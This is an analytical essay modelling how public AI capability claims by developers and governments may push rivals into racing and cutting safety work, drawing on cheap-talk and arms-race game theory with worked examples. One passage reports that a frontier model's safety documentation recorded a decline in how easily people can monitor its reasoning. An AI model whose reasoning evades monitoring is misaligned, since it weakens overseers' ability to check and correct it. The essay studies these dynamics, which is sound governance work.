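# Public claims of AI capability as signals between rivals, and whether they speed up races

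## What a capability claim is and how it could speed up a race

AI developers and governments regularly make capability claims, which are public statements about what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do. These claims reach customers, rivals, rivals' investors, and other states. One worry in AI governance is that they push rivals into racing, which means developing as fast as possible and accepting less safety work in order to be ahead. All of the rivals might do better by pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. But capability claims are easy to make and outsiders often cannot check them, so it is not obvious why a sensible rival should react to them at all.

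For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a grade in the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for ranking dangerous abilities, and earlier models had reached only the grade below, "High". A model earns the grade if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests from the past few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would work with government agencies on testing.

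A rival developer could conclude from this that OpenAI had pulled ahead, and hurry. It could equally conclude that OpenAI had slowed down, and either try to catch up or slow down as well. An investor might expect a powerful product, or a late and restricted one. When Astra came out in September, the industry analyst Patience (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the model won most of OpenAI's own benchmark comparisons with Anthropic's and Google's models, but that OpenAI's safety documentation recorded a real decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Officials in Washington could see a tool for defenders or a reason to regulate, and officials in Beijing could see a weapon in American hands. According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023), one of the basic difficulties of public signals is that the same signal can mean different things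 to different receivers.

### The forms a claim takes

OpenAI's August statement was about a declared safety threshold. Capability claims take at least five other forms, and they differ a good deal in what an outsider can check.

- Benchmark scores are the most familiar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that the model might have met test material in training, so it built a fresh set of 20 more recent flaws. A score can also change with the harness, the software around a model during a test.
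- In a demonstration, the developer shows the system doing something. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.
- A developer can decide to withhold a model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure.
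- Forecasts say what is coming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, collect several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Anthropic's chief executive thought something close to it could arrive "as early as 2026", and the head of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away.
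- Governments make statements about rivals, often by implication. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China advised a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and the US AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Both presuppose an opponent who is running. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for that picture of China, either in its public rhetoric or in the available evidence on its investment.

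In practice, these forms appear together. The post *Path to Astra* said the threshold had been crossed, gave the scores, described a working break-in to a hardened browser, disclosed delays in development and announced restricted access. Two days later, OpenAI launched the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a competitor then speeds up, it is hard to tell which part of the announcements caused it.

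### Signals, cheap talk and evidence that is hard to fake

A signal is anything a sender does or says that can change what an observer believes about the sender. The definition is deliberately broad. Rosenstock points out that it includes what a company visibly does not do or say, and that companies cannot choose which of their outputs other people treat as informative.

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, whether true or false, and binds nobody. A chief executive's forecast comes close to the pure case. A costly signal is an act or commitment that would be too expensive for a sender of the other kind to imitate: a long halt in training, say, which a developer bent on winning could not afford and a cautious one could. A noisy signal is one that a sender sometimes gives when the thing it reports is false, or fails to give when it is true. "Cannot rule out" is noisy by design,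 because a precautionary threshold will sometimes trip for a model that later turns out to fall short. (Astra did not; OpenAI confirmed the grade on 1 September.)

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an earlier version of this distinction in 1970, in a book on how states manage their images. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, says that Jervis separated signals, which an actor can issue "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder equates the pair with cheap talk and costly signals. The terms don't match exactly, since an index need not be a message and "signal" now covers both, but the idea of an index is useful for AI. A computer-checked proof is an index that the theorem holds, because anyone with the checker can run it. It is much weaker evidence of how much of the work the model did, and weaker still of what else the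 model can do.

Withholding Mythos was a less costly signal than it seemed. Anthropic turned away customers, but it charged its partners for access. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, it also released a public version with added safeguards less than three months after deeming the model too disruptive for existing safeguards. A company that wanted only publicity could have afforded to do the same.

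Observers should start out suspicious of cheap talk, because an honest sender and a dishonest one can both produce it. But the textbook inference that they should ignore it goes too far, as models of such messages show.

### Three channels from claim to race

The most discussed way a claim could speed up a race is by changing what a developer believes about its rival's position (it is ahead of us) or intent (it is racing), and one claim can change both. Claims matter more because developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and a statement about an unreleased model is one of the few glimpses a competitor gets. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models the gap between internal and public models as a lag, and finds that a longer lag makes breaking a pacing arrangement more attractive because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *The AI Risk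 Spectrum* (2025) says that when competitors announce breakthroughs, other developers come under pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. That assertion needs checking against what developers have done. Claims can also reassure rivals. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text and, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, suggested the measure as a way to help pace the frontier.

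A claim can also prompt a rival to pursue a technology by showing that it works and is worth having, even if the rival's opinion of the sender doesn't change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes this argument about military AI in smaller wars, with Ukraine as a leading example. It argues that when combat proves a prototype works, rivals see the proof and want the capability, and everyone's planning horizon shortens. Battlefield use is much stronger evidence than a press release, so the argument applies only partly to company announcements.

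Capability claims can also speed up a race by influencing investors and policymakers. A claim may sway a rival's investors even if it doesn't sway the rival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points to the quarterly pressure on public companies to show progress, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against particular regulations, including some on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in a race with China. Here talk about a rival makes it easier to develop AI quickly at home, whatever the rival does.

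### When holding back would pay

Whether a change of belief changes behaviour depends on the payoffs. Game theorists use three games to model situations where two sides would both do better by holding back than by both racing. In the table, each side either holds back or races, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for the side making the choice. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the chicken figures from *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026). The stag hunt figures are illustrative.

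| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Race alone | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Racing is better when the rival's probability of racing is | above 1/3 | anything at all | below 1/10 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each side prefers mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to race. In this example, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back yields 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing yields 3 − *p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below 1/3. At *p* = 0.2, holding back yields 3.2 and racing 2.8. If the rival then makes a claim that raises *p* to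 0.4, holding back yields 2.4 and racing 2.6, so racing becomes the better choice. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 instead of 4.

A claim can tip a listener into racing even if it is not very informative. Suppose 20 of 100 rivals are racing, and 80% of the racers would make such a claim, as would 30% of those holding back, because careful developers also like to boast. Then 16 racers and 24 non-racers make the claim, so a listener who hears it should put the chance that the rival is racing at 16 in 40, or 0.4. That is enough to tip the listener into racing, even though most of the rivals who made the claim are holding back. If both groups were equally likely to make the claim, the listener's estimate would stay at 0.2. Silence is also informative, since only 4 of the 60 quiet rivals are racing.

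How easily restraint breaks down depends on the payoffs. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* uses a stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and 1. With those payoffs, cooperating is the better choice as long as the perceived chance that the other player will defect is below 1/2, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't change the decision. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the general difficulty that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, but defection is less risky when trust is low. Jervis used the stag hunt in 1978 to explain how states that mainly want security can end up in arms races. Snyder stresses that for Jervis the perceived likelihood that others will defect is what matters, and perceptions are often wrong.

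In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rival. Racing earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. A claim about the rival's intentions therefore cannot change the decision. However, real developers also choose how hard to race, which a model with only two options leaves out.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. If swerving means staying out of the race, each side does best by racing alone, and both racing is a disaster, so a player who becomes convinced that the other will not swerve should swerve. A boast that would start a race in a stag hunt can therefore end one in chicken, which gives each side a reason to boast first. Economists call the moves in a stag hunt strategic complements, because one side's aggression makes an aggressive reply more attractive. The moves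 in chicken are strategic substitutes, because one side's aggression makes backing down more attractive to the other.

Feasibility claims change the payoffs a player expects. If an announcement persuades a player in the stag hunt above that racing alone is worth 3.5 rather than 3, the tipping point drops from 1/3 to 1/5, even if the player's view of its rival stays the same. If the perceived value of racing alone rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

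### Racing without a race

Some writers doubt that the incentives in AI form a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Chess champions may be playing furiously, but they are not in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. She also describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters to her because people use "we must win the race" to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race, and people's hurrying does not establish that. Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

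Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show this in the payoffs. They start from the prisoner's dilemma in the table, lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. These numbers give that conclusion little support. Racing ties with holding back if the rival is certain to hold back and beats it if there is any chance the rival will race, so even the faintest alarming claim would be enough to favor racing. The two authors warn against reading much into the exact figures and put more weight on the point that a country can influence its rival's choice. By racing, it may convince the rival that racing is necessary and so bring about the race it feared.

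They also judged in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment, talent that still moved between laboratories and countries, and the many leading models whose weights anyone could download. This judgement is mainly about states. A company earns revenue from its next release whether or not AGI turns out to be worth having, so it can be in a commercial race even if its country is not racing.

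## Models of cheap talk: when costless claims start or prevent a race

A costless message can carry information only if different senders want different replies. An airline can believe a passenger who asks for an aisle seat, because a passenger who prefers the window would gain nothing by asking for the aisle. In a race, however, if saying "we intend to go slowly" made a rival slow down, a reckless developer would say it as readily as a cautious one, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

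Even when senders do want different replies, listeners may ignore them. If listeners ignore all messages, senders have no reason to match their words to what they know, and if the words are unrelated to what senders know, listeners have no reason to pay attention. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Economists call it a "babbling" equilibrium, and Baliga and Sjöström (2004) point out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that every cheap-talk game has one. A model can therefore show that talk could start or stop a race, but not that it will.

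### How a small chance of a committed racer starts a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström use an arms race for convenience, but say their arguments apply wherever players would like to coordinate but each has private preferences unrelated to the others', as in a bank run. Two developers deciding whether to race could be another case. Each side's payoffs are as follows.

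| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Hold back | −*d* | 0 |

Here *d* is the loss from being caught unarmed, μ is the gain from being the only one armed, and *c* is the cost of arming. Each player knows only its own *c*, which varies because leaders differ in how much they care about prestige, money and their other goals. Since *c* is always below *d*, a player who is certain that the rival will arm will arm too. A player whose *c* is below μ arms whatever the rival does. Everyone else is in a stag hunt and would hold back if sure that the rival would too. A player who thinks the rival will arm with probability *p* arms if *c* is no more than (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.

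Suppose *d* is 10, μ is 0.5, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. One player in 16 is then a committed racer. The other players face a 6% chance of meeting one, so under the arming rule, any of them with a cost below 1.09 will also arm. That brings the share of players who arm to 14%. Everyone can work this out, so the cutoff rises to 1.80, which takes in 22% of players. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise the share to 33%, 45%, 60%, 78%, 98% and finally 100%. Without any communication or any mistake in reasoning, both sides arm with certainty, although 15 players in 16 would prefer that neither did.

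Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens however rare the committed racers are, as long as there are some and costs satisfy their "multiplier condition". The condition requires that, for every cost *c*, the share of players with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*. Evenly spread costs meet it. It fails when low-cost players are scarce, because a high-cost player then has little reason to fear meeting one. The fear also stops building if one side's preferences are public knowledge, because it has to be mutual to grow.

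The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone would arm against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, relax it by letting some costs exceed *d*. If costs in the example run up to 12 instead of 8, one player in six would never arm, and the share who arm falls from 100% to 20%. The share falls this far because the players who would never arm reassure those next to them in the chain, who reassure others in turn. For AI, it therefore matters whether some developers would refuse to race even if they were sure to fall behind, and whether their rivals know such developers exist.

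### Who says what, and why

In the cheap-talk version, each government announces "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing whether to arm, but the announcement isn't binding. Tougher governments would say Dove just as gentler ones would, because every government prefers an unarmed rival. Baliga and Sjöström prove that even if tougher governments did say Hawk and gentler ones Dove, the arms race would still be certain.

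The equilibrium they find instead has three groups, with the ends of the range saying the same thing and the middle saying something else.

| Type | Says | If the rival says Dove | If the rival says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (high cost) | Dove | Holds back | Arms |
| Fairly tough (lower cost) | Hawk | Arms | Holds back |
| Very tough (lowest cost, including all committed racers) | Dove | Arms | Arms |

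Very tough players will arm in any case and mainly want the rival not to, so they say "Dove", the message most likely to achieve this. Normal players say Dove because it lets them live in peace with other normal players, who are the majority. Fairly tough players care most about matching whatever the rival does. If they said Dove, they would have to guess whether a rival who also said Dove was sincere, and their cost of arming is too low for that gamble to be attractive. They avoid this uncertainty by saying "Hawk". Two hawks recognise each other as players who are not committed racers, and both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both arm.

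The separation helps because fairly tough players no longer say "Dove." Normal players had feared them because they, in turn, feared the very tough. A normal player who hears "Dove" now knows that the rival is either normal or very tough, and if the very tough are rare enough, holding back is worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström show that when committed racers are very rare, cheap talk can cut the chance of an arms race from one to almost zero.

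Committed racers must be extremely rare for both sides to hold back almost always. With μ at 0.5, so that one player in 16 is a committed racer, the model gives a 41% chance that both sides hold back. With μ at 0.05, or one committed racer in 160, the chance is 70%, and in a further 20% of cases a very tough player arms alone against a normal one who believed its message. Reaching 96% takes a μ of 0.0005, or one committed racer in 16,000. A player's incentive to choose one message over the other can also be slight. With μ at 0.05, a fairly tough player whose cost is 1.2 loses 1.15 on average by saying Hawk and 1.16 by saying Dove and then arming, so a small misjudgement would be enough to change what it says. The model also has a second informative equilibrium, in which peace prevails only about half the time even when committed racers are vanishingly rare.

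Baliga and Sjöström match the three strategies to historical cases. Britain was a sincere dove when it proposed a pause in battleship building to Germany before the First World War. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk but later concluded arms control agreements. Because the two economists chose the cases to fit, the cases illustrate the strategies but do not test the model.

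Applied to AI, the model suggests that a developer loudly promising in public to race might hold back if its rival did too, while the developers most committed to racing would be among those promising caution. Such statements don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer's best choice is the same whatever its rival does.

### A third party that wants conflict

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström model a public statement made by a third party instead of by the two leaders. Leaders A and B again choose between a hawkish and a dovish action. Before they do, an extremist in A's country, who knows how hawkish A really is, makes a public statement. Everybody knows that the extremist wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, when he led the Israeli opposition.

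If actions are strategic complements, as in a stag hunt, the extremist can cause a conflict that neither leader wants. A provocation makes B more hawkish, which the extremist dislikes, so it is worth making only if it also turns A hawkish. It would not change the choice of a leader who was going to be hawkish anyway, or of one too dovish to respond. B can therefore infer from a provocation that A is wavering and about to turn hawkish. B prepares for that, and A turns hawkish because B is preparing, which confirms B's inference.

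Silence also makes matters worse. B infers from it that A is not a waverer, and the waverers were players who would have stayed peaceful if nobody had spoken. Ruling them out makes A more likely to be a hawk. In the example with costs up to 12, each leader is hawkish 20% of the time when there is no extremist. Adding the extremist raises the chance that both are hawkish from 4% to 44%. Milder numbers would give a smaller jump, because this example is close to the point where fear takes over completely. But the harm is general, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of both leaders does worse, including the hawks who agree with the extremist.

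If actions are strategic substitutes, as in chicken, the same extremist has no influence. Anything that made B more hawkish would make A back down, which is the opposite of what he wants. He would therefore always choose the calmer message, and neither side would learn anything from it. A pacifist does have influence in that game, because a peace rally signals that A is about to give way. A then does give way, and B becomes more aggressive. Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) that "dovish extremist action cannot work", but this is true only under strategic complements. In that case the pacifist wants both sides calm and always sends the calming message, so the pacifist has no credibility.

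It is natural to ask why the leaders don't just ignore the extremist. The babbling equilibrium is available to them, but neither can move to it alone, because a leader who ignores a provocation while the other reacts is caught unprepared. Domestic politics can remove the option altogether. If B's leader gains enough popularity from hitting back at provocations, Baliga and Sjöström show that, under some further conditions on costs, the equilibrium in which everyone ignores them no longer exists. (The message is then no longer pure cheap talk, since it changes what a hawkish reply is worth.)

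### Whether a developer or a lobbyist fits the part

Neither economist mentions AI here, so treating a developer or a lobbyist as the extremist is an interpretation. An American company would fit the role if it wanted Washington to subsidise AI and remove regulation, and wanted Beijing to hold back. If the company had good access to American officials, it might know better than Beijing how close they were to starting a crash programme. By campaigning publicly about the race with China, the company would then reveal to Beijing that Washington was wavering, and Beijing's preparations would push Washington into starting the programme.

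The fit is poor in several respects. In the model, the extremist tells A nothing that A doesn't already know, and A changes course only because it expects B to do so. Lobbying mostly tries to persuade the home government directly, and can succeed even if nobody abroad hears it. A company's statements are also usually about its own AI models, which reveal little about its government's attitude. A well-connected lobbyist therefore resembles the extremist more than a laboratory announcing a benchmark score does.

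The alarm's effect also depends on the company's preferences. Suppose its contracts grow with international tension, so it wants Beijing to race too. It would then raise the alarm whatever it knew about Washington, and if Beijing understood this, it would learn nothing from the alarm. The extremist in the model is dangerous partly because provoking B hurts him, so he does it selectively. The mechanism requires strategic complements, meaning that each side is more inclined to be aggressive when it expects the other to be. Baliga and Sjöström find that it still works if there is a small chance that B would back down when provoked, but not if the chance is large.

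### Exaggerating and concealing capability

These models are about intent, whereas most capability claims are about what a system can do. With such claims, it is less obvious what the sender should want its rival to believe. A developer that appears far ahead may convince its rival to give up or to work faster. The developer has a reason to exaggerate its progress if it expects the rival to give up, and to understate it if it expects the rival to speed up.

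*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) explains why a state in a crisis cannot take its opponent's claims of strength at face value. If simply asserting strength won concessions, a weak state would assert it too. The risk of provoking a harmful response can restore some credibility. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models threatened states that can back down, stand firm, build arms, change alliances or strike first. In this model, an adversary's cheap talk can change what the threatened states believe about its intentions. The same reasoning seems to extend to claims of AI capability. If a boast may bring either a concession or a build-up, a developer that could not survive the build-up has reason to keep quiet, which makes the remaining boasts a little more credible.

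Slantchev models a strong state that hides its strength. One state makes a demand. The other decides whether to pay for extra forces, then either accepts the demand or goes to war. The extra forces are worth buying only against a strong opponent, so a strong state sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak one would make. It gets less if the demand is accepted, but faces a worse-prepared enemy if it is not. Slantchev wants to explain China's conduct in Korea in 1950, when it secretly moved over 300,000 troops across the border while American commanders estimated about 70,000. If he is right, a state's failure to show strength is only weak evidence that it lacks strength. An AI developer with a large unannounced lead could have a similar motive if its rival would respond to the news with a crash programme. However, the developers' rivalry does not end in war, and the rival may learn of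 the lead anyway when the product ships.

Secrecy can also be part of the original decision to build. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets and invest in military capacity before they bargain. The states still have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about how much they have built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* traces arms races to a conflict of interest combined with doubt about whether one side can sustain higher spending. These results suggest that a developer may want to be vague about its staying power (its money, chips and talent) as well as about its models. They do not establish that concealment wins better terms. In Slantchev's model, a strong state that feigns weakness accepts worse terms in bargaining and benefits only if bargaining fails.

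When a capability can be verified, refusing verification can itself reveal information. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may have built a dangerous weapon and can let in inspectors who never make mistakes. If the great power facing it is fearful and would attack only to remove the weapon, a country without the weapon would welcome inspectors, so refusing them reveals that the country has it. If the great power is greedy and would attack only a defenceless country, a country with the weapon would display it, so refusal reveals that the country has none. Refusal leaves the great power uncertain only when the country doesn't know which kind of power it is facing.

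In that case ambiguity can prevent an attack. Suppose the greedy power attacks if it thinks the chance of a weapon is below 30%, and the fearful one attacks if it thinks the chance is above 60%. A small country that invests just enough to put the chance at 30%, and reveals nothing, is safe from both. If the truth came out automatically, the greedy power would attack if there was no weapon, and the fearful one would attack if there was. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, add that the ability to keep an enemy guessing can replace arming, and that tough messages that trigger inspections always raise the risk that the small country will arm.

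A published benchmark score is the nearest thing AI has to such an inspection, though harnesses and leaked test material can distort it. Observers tend to assume that a developer withholding a standard score has a bad one. In the model, that inference holds only when everyone knows that the developer would want to show a good score. A developer might withhold a good score to avoid alarming a rival or a regulator.

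### One claim, several audiences

Developers can rarely choose who hears a public claim. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a nation that faces two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if it is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. The nation sometimes does best to stay vague about its strength, depending on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

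AI developers have a more mixed audience. Investors reward strength, regulators may respond to it with restrictions, and it may discourage or alarm rivals. A claim made to all of them at once can be more reliable than a claim made to one. Suppose investors' belief in a claim is worth 5 to a developer that has the model it describes and 3 to one that doesn't, because the second will struggle to meet the targets that come with the money, and that scrutiny from regulators who believe the claim lowers either developer's payoff by 4. The developer with the model gains 1 by making the claim and the one without it loses 1, so only the first makes it, and everyone can believe it. If the regulators stop listening, both developers gain by making the claim, so nobody can learn from it which one has the model.

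In this example, the rival learns the truth because a regulator also hears the claim. But if being thought dangerous brings a developer government contracts instead of restrictions, regulators and investors both reward the same boast. The developer then has no incentive to be honest, and the rival cannot learn the truth from what it says.

### When noise calms and when it inflames

A rival that hears such a claim has to decide how much weight to give it. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, racing becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 1/3. Baliga and Sjöström's arming rule gives a similar threshold, (*c* − μ)/(*d* − μ), which rises with the player's cost of arming, *c*, so 1/3 does not apply to every player.

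Suppose a rival has already chosen whether to race, and that rivals make a certain claim 90% of the time if they are racing and 30% of the time if they are holding back. A listener who initially puts the chance that the rival is racing at 0.2 should raise it to 0.43 after hearing the claim (0.18 divided by 0.18 + 0.24). That is above the threshold, so the listener races. A listener who starts at 0.5 would race if no messages were possible, but if the rival could make the claim and doesn't, the listener's estimate drops to 0.125 and it holds back. The table also shows what happens when restrained rivals make the claim twice as often.

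| Starting belief | Restrained rivals who make the claim | Belief after a claim | Belief after silence | How often the listener races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.03 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 | Never |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |

When more restrained rivals falsely claim to be ahead, a listener that starts out trusting its rival becomes less likely to race, while one that starts out suspicious becomes more likely to. The trusting listener races only if a claim raises its suspicion enough, and a claim is weaker evidence of racing when more restrained rivals also make it. If the listener starts with a 0.2 probability that its rival is racing, racers must be more than twice as likely as restrained rivals to make the claim, which is no longer true once 45% of restrained rivals make it. Only silence can reassure the suspicious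 listener. As false claims become more common, fewer restrained rivals stay silent, so this listener is reassured less often, even though silence still persuades it when it occurs.

Silence is less informative when some racers also keep quiet. If only half of racers made the claim, and 30% of restrained rivals still did, silence would lower the suspicious listener's estimated probability of facing a racer only to 0.42, and the listener would race whether or not it heard the claim.

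The listener can be better off even when there is more racing. With accurate claims, a listener that trusts them averages 3.32, against 3.2 if it always holds back, because it less often holds back while its rival races. Restrained rivals do worse. Their average falls from 4 to 2.8 because nearly a third of them make the claim and the listener races in response. If they expected this, they would boast less, which would make the remaining claims more alarming. They might still boast if investors were paying them to.

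All of this assumes that listeners know how common false claims are. Suppose a listener still believes that 30% of restrained rivals make the claim when the true figure has risen to 60%. On hearing a claim, it puts the chance that the rival is racing at 0.43, although the evidence supports only 0.27. It then races 66% of the time instead of never, and in most of those cases the rival was holding back. More false claims lead credulous listeners to race more, whatever they believed at the start. Credulous listeners also make deception more rewarding, so false claims are likely to multiply. A rival's own engineers may know how far to discount an announcement, but if its investors or government don't, they can push it into racing against its better judgement.

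## Models of races in which rivals' progress is known, hidden or seen late

Capability claims could make a race more dangerous even if all of them were true and every rival believed them. The effect depends on what the rivals learn. A developer that learns it is level with its rival has a reason to cut corners that it would not have if it learned it was years behind. News that a rival has stopped, however, can give a developer a reason to stop too.

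### Level rivals and distant rivals

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work takes effort away from performance, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. According to the abstract, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and so, surprisingly, does information about one another's capabilities.

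*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for a race between two rivals. If one side wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and both rivals know that A's capability exceeds B's by 0.45. If A wins with a safety level of 0.5, B's expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, so B would cut its own safety level almost to 0.05 if that let it win. To stay ahead, A can set its safety level no higher than its lead plus B's 0.05, or 0.5. A then wins with a 50% risk of disaster. If A's lead is only 0.09, the same reasoning gives A a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.9 or more, A can be completely safe and still win.

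Publishing capabilities therefore leads rivals to cut safety if they find they are close, but reduces the pressure to do so if they find they are far apart. The table shows which effect is larger by comparing the average risk under different assumptions about what rivals know. It uses the formulas for an enmity of 0.9, with each side's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit.

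| Upper limit of capability | Neither side knows any capability | Each side knows only its own | Both sides know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Rivals are most careful when they don't know their own capability. Moving from private to public knowledge raises the risk in the bottom two rows but lowers it slightly in the top one, so publicity is not always worse than secrecy, even under Armstrong's rule that the best performer always wins. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from rivals who happen to be close, and such pairs become proportionally rarer as the range of capabilities widens. When each side knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak rivals who gamble. A weak rival can win only if the other side is weak too, and the chance that both are weak falls with the square of the range.

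### How decisive a small lead is

That rule is extreme, because the slightest edge in performance settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a contest function. If the two sides' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, where *k* is capability minus safety, side 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong's rule is the limit as *m* goes to infinity.

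For two equal rivals, the effect of decisiveness can be calculated directly. Each wins half the time, so giving up a little safety lowers its expected payoff by half that amount. It also raises its chance of winning by *m*/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s*. The loss and the gain balance when *s* is 2/(*m*η), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. For unequal rivals, the balance has to be found numerically. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster with enmity at 0.9. With a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe and still match a rival that does no safety work.

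| Decisiveness *m* | Risk if the rivals are level | Risk if one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

Learning that the race is close is very bad news at a decisiveness of 6 or 20 but good news at 2, where neither of two level rivals gains enough from cutting safety to do it. A rival that is far behind still cuts its safety to about 0.7, because it would otherwise have little chance of winning, and it wins about a fifth of the time.

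This is why the 2016 result can reverse. As decisiveness falls, evenly matched rivals who know they are even quickly become more careful. Rivals who know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because they are not reacting to a close race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6, and less dangerous when it is below 6. Armstrong's result therefore holds when a small lead nearly decides the race, enmity is high and capabilities vary widely. When luck matters more, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private. Rivals who know nothing, even about themselves, are never in more danger than rivals who know only their own capability.

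It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and suggest looking at how sure researchers are about what success will require. They use the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased spending. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then.

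If the model is right about certainty, a capability claim can make a race more dangerous without changing anybody's view of who is ahead. When a developer shows that a training method works, and keeps working with more computing power, its rivals learn that effort will reliably turn into progress. In the model, this raises decisiveness, which reduces safety among evenly matched rivals.

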